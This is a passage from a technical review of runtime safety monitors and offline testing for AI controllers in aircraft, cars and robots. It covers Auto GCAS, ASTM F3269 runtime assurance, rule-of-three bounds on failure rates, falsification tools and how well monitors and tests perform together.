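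The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, which protects against mistakes by pilots, has the longest operational record. It compares the aircraft's position and motion with a digital map of the terrain. According to *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014), the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up if a crash is imminent.

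ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as an example of runtime assurance. The pilot takes the place of the AI controller, and an autopilot is the backup. The system intervenes at the last moment, much like a reachability filter, because the Air Force requires it to activate only when needed. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an early recovery would interfere with the mission. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of nearby terrain.

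The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a case in which a trainee lost consciousness under high acceleration and the system flew the recovery maneuver. This is strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, because an unconscious pilot cannot pull up.

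The number of saves does not give a success rate, because it leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but this figure is not a count of actual outcomes.

Auto GCAS is a useful precedent because it shows that a monitor can override a human pilot in regular service and save lives. But its task is unusually well suited to monitoring, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and one maneuver usually avoids it. Cars in traffic and robots beside people have none of these advantages.

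### AI agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight software. AI agents flew it in 12 tests in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In September 2023, it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour and distances between the jets as short as 2,000 feet. A jet at that speed covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot little time to react.

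The team started with defensive maneuvers and later moved on to more aggressive ones. The AI agents also had to respect fixed limits. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which developed some of the agents, lists a minimum altitude among the criteria for breaking off an engagement. Pilots were aboard throughout and could take control. On a flight with the Secretary of the Air Force in the front seat, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the 310th Space Wing's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that test pilots were still flying with the AI in early 2026 so that they could disengage it.

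These tests show that learned controllers can fly a real fighter within limits and under human supervision, but they provide little evidence of how well automatic monitoring works. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, but omits how often a monitor or safety pilot intervened. Even if no flight had needed an intervention, the true rate could be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. The flights are also harder to pool because later ones tested different software from earlier ones.

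### What aviation standards accept

Conventional certification of aircraft software relies on evidence about how engineers designed and tested it, and neural networks do not fit this process well. The ASTM standard F3269 offers runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition. With runtime assurance, an aircraft may use a component that lacks the usual evidence if a monitor and backup keep the aircraft's behavior within fixed bounds. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard mainly addresses unmanned aircraft but may also apply to crewed ones.

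The monitor, the switch and the backup still need conventional assurance evidence. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the standard they helped draft, that these parts must meet the same assurance level as the function they protect. If an error in the function could destroy the aircraft, the monitor has to meet the strictest level. A learned monitor, such as a probe on a network's activations, would therefore face the same certification problem as the AI controller.

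Designers also have to show where the protection works. The standard defines coverage as

coverage = (states where at least one monitor works) ∩ (states where at least one backup works)

Suppose a car's monitor works in clear weather on any road surface, and its backup works in any weather but only on dry roads. The coverage is then clear weather on dry roads. The standard allows the system to operate only within its coverage, so it could not operate on wet roads even if the monitor detected every danger there.

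The F3269 standard treats a working monitor and backup as evidence that the aircraft stays within its bounds, not that the AI component performs well. It warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor component. Following the standard does not guarantee approval, since the aviation authority decides whether to accept the evidence.

Europe is still developing its rules for machine learning in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal opened a three-month consultation and that EASA planned a second one for 2026. EASA based this work on its earlier guidance for machine learning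 that assists or cooperates with people.

He and Schumann used EASA's first guidance, from 2021, to plan the evidence for their taxiing system. The guidance's objectives cover the intended operation, the safety assessment, the data, the learning process and the mitigation of remaining risks. They propose their runtime monitor for risk mitigation. Because certification requires all the objectives, they would still need evidence about the network's training data and learning process.

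## What monitoring and offline testing each find

Certifying an aircraft with an AI component takes both test evidence and a monitor, because the two provide partly different evidence. With a self-driving car, for example, engineers can simulate the car ahead braking hard on ice a thousand times without hurting anyone. A monitor works only on the road, in traffic the engineers don't control, but it can slow the car down when a drive would otherwise go wrong.

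| | Offline testing | Runtime monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situations covered | Those that engineers can simulate or stage, including rare and dangerous ones | Those that occur in operation, including ones that nobody thought of |
| What it can change | The controller, the monitor and the operating limits | The next actions in the present run |
| When the cost falls | Before deployment, in simulation time and engineers' work | At every control step, and with every false alarm |
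| What a clean result means | No violation in the situations tested | No danger that the monitor could recognize |

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers and articles, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring as testing extended into operation. This is only partly right, because a test can lead engineers to repair the controller, while a monitor only changes the outcome of a single run.

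A monitoring log can also be clean because the monitor missed violations. *LabGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for laboratory robots and reports few violations, but in its main experiments the monitoring layer itself counted them. Only one experiment, on pouring, had an independent check of the outcome.

### How many test runs a failure rate takes

Suppose a controller completes *n* random test runs without a violation. If it failed in a share *p* of all runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

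*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. By this rule, 100 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and it takes 300,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

The fastest of Mosaic's cruise-control simulations took 7.7 s per run, so 300,000 runs would take one laptop 27 days. That is feasible, but the result is weaker than it sounds because each run covers only 50 s of driving. One failure in 100,000 runs is one in about 1,400 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would drive that many hours in a day and a half.

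A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. To show that the rate is below 5%, an engineer needs 59 clean runs, or 93 runs with one failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies reinforcement-learning policies this way, uses a lower confidence level of 90% and needs 45 clean runs. It also notes that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

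The bound holds only for independent runs drawn from the same distribution as operation. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a set-up or an operator, so 50 trials in one afternoon may provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones. It adds that the bound does not hold if engineers stop testing whenever the results look good. They also have to restart the count after each change to the controller, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

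Matching the distribution of operation is usually the harder condition to meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reports that existing test cases often do not follow it. Suppose 1% of a car's trips are in snow, but the simulator has no snow. A controller that fails on every snowy trip could still pass all 300,000 tests, and its real failure rate would be 1,000 times the bound.

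### Falsification as a search for low robustness

Random testing estimates how often a controller fails, while falsification searches for a single failure by trying to drive the robustness below zero. Falsification tools do not sample their inputs at random, so the rule of three does not apply to their runs, and a counterexample does not show how common such failures are.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the search with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 s. An input consists of seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 s and joined by smooth curves, so the search has ten dimensions. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 s, for a robustness of about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it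 reaches 120.2, for a robustness of −0.2. Random sampling found no counterexample in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each.

Robustness helps a search build on its best attempts because a value of +0.4 is closer to a violation than +30. But robustness is hard to minimize. For an "always" requirement, only the worst moment counts, so changing the input in a way that affects only other moments leaves the value the same. If the requirement concerns the gear, which takes only whole-number values, robustness changes in steps and gives the search no slope to follow. Falsification tools therefore use methods that don't need derivatives. One of these, CMA-ES, samples a group of inputs, then shifts its sampling towards those with lower robustness.

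These methods can still settle in a local optimum, an input that looks better than everything close to it. Xie and colleagues say this is why conventional falsification does poorly on AI controllers. Suppose gentle braking by the lead car brings the gap down to 22 m, but slightly harder braking makes the AI controller respond sooner, so the gap stays above 23 m. A local search would stop at the gentle braking. The real fault might appear only when the lead car brakes twice in quick succession, a pattern that was rare in the network's training data, and the robustness values near 22 m would not guide the search towards it.

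One remedy is to reward variety as well as low robustness. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a tool for testing neural-network controllers. The tool keeps inputs that increase a coverage measure and uses them to guide further searches.

### Mosaic's falsification experiment

Xie and colleagues use Mosaic's abstract model to choose starting points for their search. The search keeps a queue of input signals, which are random at first. It simulates the signal at the front of the queue, then tries variations generated by a local optimizer. After each run without a violation, Mosaic looks up the model cell that the system occupied at 5 s and runs the same query as the monitor. If the query predicts danger, the signal goes to the back of the queue and later becomes a new starting point.

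The comparison tested Mosaic against random sampling, the established tool Breach with CMA-ES, and a version of Mosaic that refills the queue at random instead of using the model. It covered 16 combinations of controller and requirement, with 30 trials for each method. By the paper's count, Mosaic was best or tied for best in 13 of the 16. The table shows how many of the 30 trials found a violation of the first cruise-control requirement.

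| Cruise controller | Random | Breach | Mosaic, random queue | Mosaic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| SAC | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| TD3 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Network 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Network 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |

On network 1, Mosaic found a violation in 14 of 30 trials, while Breach found none. Random sampling also beat Breach there, as one would expect if Breach's search kept settling in a local optimum. A second requirement allowed the car 5 s to restore its distance. Over both requirements and all five controllers, the success rates were 8% for random sampling, 29% for Breach, 37% for Mosaic with a random queue and 48% for Mosaic. The model therefore accounts for a little over half of Mosaic's lead over Breach.

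The comparison leaves out the runs used to build Mosaic's model. On network 1, Mosaic's successful trials took 51 simulations on average, but building the model first took 20,000 runs. If Mosaic labels a cell unsafe only when a recorded state broke the requirement, those runs already contained counterexamples, and the engineer could have looked them up. The results table also has three pairs of entries with identical average times and simulation counts for different methods and requirements. These look like copying errors, and they affect two of the comparisons that Mosaic won by smaller margins.

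These results are not directly comparable with the monitoring results for the same network, because the two experiments define safety differently. The falsification requirement includes the braking allowance used in the model's labels, while the monitoring score omits it. The falsification requirement is therefore stricter, and every run that breaks the safe distance should also violate it. In the monitoring experiment, network 1 broke the safe distance in 49% of time steps over 100 random runs, so at least 49 of those runs contained a violation. Random sampling should then have found a counterexample within a few simulations in nearly every trial, but it succeeded in only 5 of 30, after 83 simulations on average. Either the inputs, the safe distance or the controller differed between the experiments, or one of the tables is wrong. The falsification figures can still be used to compare search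 methods, but not to determine how many of the violations the monitor would have prevented.

### Falsification tools in 2025 and 2026

The main public comparison is ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which each tool gets ten attempts per problem and usually up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Eight tools took part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) declares no winner because the tools have different strengths and not all attempted every problem.

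Language models are the newest search method. GLLMPro, new in 2026, prompts GPT-5 to propose inputs and gives it the robustness of earlier ones. One test problem is a neural network that holds a levitating magnet near a reference position. On the version with the wider tolerance, which is harder to violate, GLLMPro found a violation in all ten attempts, using 170 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in four attempts.

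Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool using a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and tested it on 21 problems from the 2025 competition, where it ranked first or tied for first on 14. In the car example, it proposed full throttle on the first attempt, because the name "throttle" makes the answer obvious. When an even smaller model was given inputs identified only by number, it needed 25 simulations on average.

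Names help less when the fault lies inside a network. On the magnet problem with the ordinary tolerance, the tool succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. The tool failed in every attempt with the wider tolerance and on a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The tool had only 100 simulations per attempt, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

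A failed search can be weak evidence that a system has no violations, as the steam condenser shows. None of the tools that reported a result for it in 2026 found a violation. But a year earlier FReaK, a tool that did not enter in 2026, had found one in each of ten attempts, using 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a simpler model to recorded runs and calculates which input brings that model closest to a violation.

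Some tools try to estimate how much a failed search could have missed. Part-X estimates, with 95% confidence, the largest share of possible inputs that could violate the requirement. For one version of the condenser problem, it reported a share of zero, although FReaK found counterexamples. It also reported zero for a problem with five cars in a row, after finding violations in nine of ten attempts. The true share in these cases may be tiny, but it is not zero. Part-X's bounds depend on a statistical model of the robustness and are not proofs.

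Formal verification can give stronger evidence of safety than a clean test result, because it covers every input in a given range. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the best tool settled all 50 instances of a cruise-control benchmark, proving 34 and finding counterexamples for the other 16. The fifth-placed tool settled only 19. A proof covers only the stated property and the model of the car, so the real car could still fail because of a worn brake or a faulty gap sensor.

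### How tests and monitors supply each other

Most monitors in this field are built from test data. Mosaic's model, MORTAR's predictor and the margins of the conformal monitors all come from recorded runs, usually simulated ones. For Zheng and colleagues, too, testing identifies the failure modes to watch for and calibrates the alarm thresholds.

Counterexamples from falsification are useful for training a monitor, since ordinary runs contain few failures. They do not belong in a conformal calibration set, which must have the same distribution as the data the monitor receives in operation. A calibration set full of worst cases usually makes the margin too large, so the monitor raises too many false alarms and the stated probability no longer describes normal operation.

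Monitors can also improve tests. CRLFal, another of the 2026 competition tools, trains a policy to choose inputs that cause a violation. An online STL monitor evaluates the run at every step, so the policy gets feedback during the run instead of a single robustness value at the end. Once a system is in operation, its monitors can record situations missing from the training data. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends feeding these back into the design, for example as new training scenarios. Alarms alone give a biased sample because they leave out the dangers the monitor missed, so engineers should also review some randomly chosen runs without alarms.

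### Testing the controller, monitor and backup together

A good controller, an accurate monitor and a sound backup can still form an unsafe system. Suppose two cars drive 30 m apart at 20 m/s, the gap must stay at least 20 m, and the monitor checks every 5 s. Just after a check, the lead car starts to brake at 2 m/s² and the AI controller fails to respond. The gap falls below 20 m after 3.2 s. A backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s² could have prevented this by taking over within 1.4 s, but the next check comes at 5 s. Testing the monitor on recorded states would show that its judgements at both checks were correct, and testing the backup would also reveal no fault. A falsification search on the complete system could find the fault because it varies when the lead car brakes.

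*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, reports a similar gap for neural networks. Haq and colleagues found several safety violations in closed-loop simulation that testing the network alone had missed. The survey therefore recommends evaluating a monitor inside its system by running the same scenarios with and without it.

Intervention also creates behavior that cannot appear when the AI controller is tested alone, such as rapid switching between controllers, or a robot hand that stops moving to avoid dropping an object. An engineer can search for these faults directly by adding requirements for the whole system, for example that control switches between controllers at most twice in any 10 s.

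*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for such tests. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor, and availability cost is the performance lost by using it. Safety gain can be negative, as it was for Mosaic in fuel control.

Adding monitors can make a system safer but less available. In tests on vision-based landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined monitors of the operating conditions, the input and the network. The combined safety gain was nearly the sum of the individual gains, but each added monitor reduced availability further.

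### The case against relying on monitors

A monitor could give developers an excuse to ship a poor controller, even though a system with a poor controller suffers more when its monitor gets worse. Suppose controller A would fail in 1% of runs and its monitor misses 10% of those failures, while controller B would fail in 10% of runs and its monitor misses 1% of those failures. Both systems fail in 0.1% of runs. If fog then raises each monitor's miss rate by 10 percentage points, system A fails in 0.2% of runs and system B in 1.1%. Setting a minimum standard for the AI controller with the monitor switched off, which engineers can check safely in simulation, and publishing how often the monitor intervenes would address this problem, but only if someone enforces the standard.

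Another objection is that monitoring leaves faults in place. A controller that brakes too late for motorcycles will do so every time, and each successful intervention makes the fault easier to ignore. If a fleet meets this situation 1,000 times a year and the monitor misses 1% of cases, the fault still causes ten violations a year. Defenders of monitoring can reply that the interventions reveal the fault and keep the fleet safer while engineers repair it. This is a good reply if the team investigates its logs. But a retrained controller needs new tests, and a monitor calibrated on the old controller may no longer suit the new one.

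Some failures give no usable warning. If another car cuts in 15 m ahead, the 20 m requirement is already broken at the first reading. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has designers consider whether the system can detect that it is leaving the safe region and whether a recovery function can still act on it. If a fifth of violations come without such a warning, even a perfect monitor and backup can prevent at most 80% of all violations. Preventing the rest depends on decisions made before the run, such as setting a longer following distance or a lower speed limit. Offline tests can inform these decisions by identifying the situations in which warnings come too late. If all sensors are lost, the same source suggests slowing down and stopping as a simple fallback.

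These objections are strong against using a monitor in place of testing or repair, but much weaker against adding one to a well-tested controller. By the rule of three, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes more failure-free trials than most real-world test programs can run.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared testing alone with testing plus monitoring under equal effort. Xie and colleagues used their model for both testing and monitoring, but with different requirements and no shared budget. Studies that replay scenarios with and without a monitor show what the monitor adds to a finished controller, but not whether finding and repairing the controller's faults would have achieved more with the same effort.

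A fair experiment would give two teams the same controller and the same number of simulations and working hours. One team would use them only for falsification and retraining. The other would also build a monitor, calibrate it and test the combined system. A third party would then measure violations and task performance on runs that neither team had seen. Each system would need about 4,700 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1% and 0.5%. A fast simulator could complete these in a few hours, but most robot laboratories could manage far fewer on real machines.
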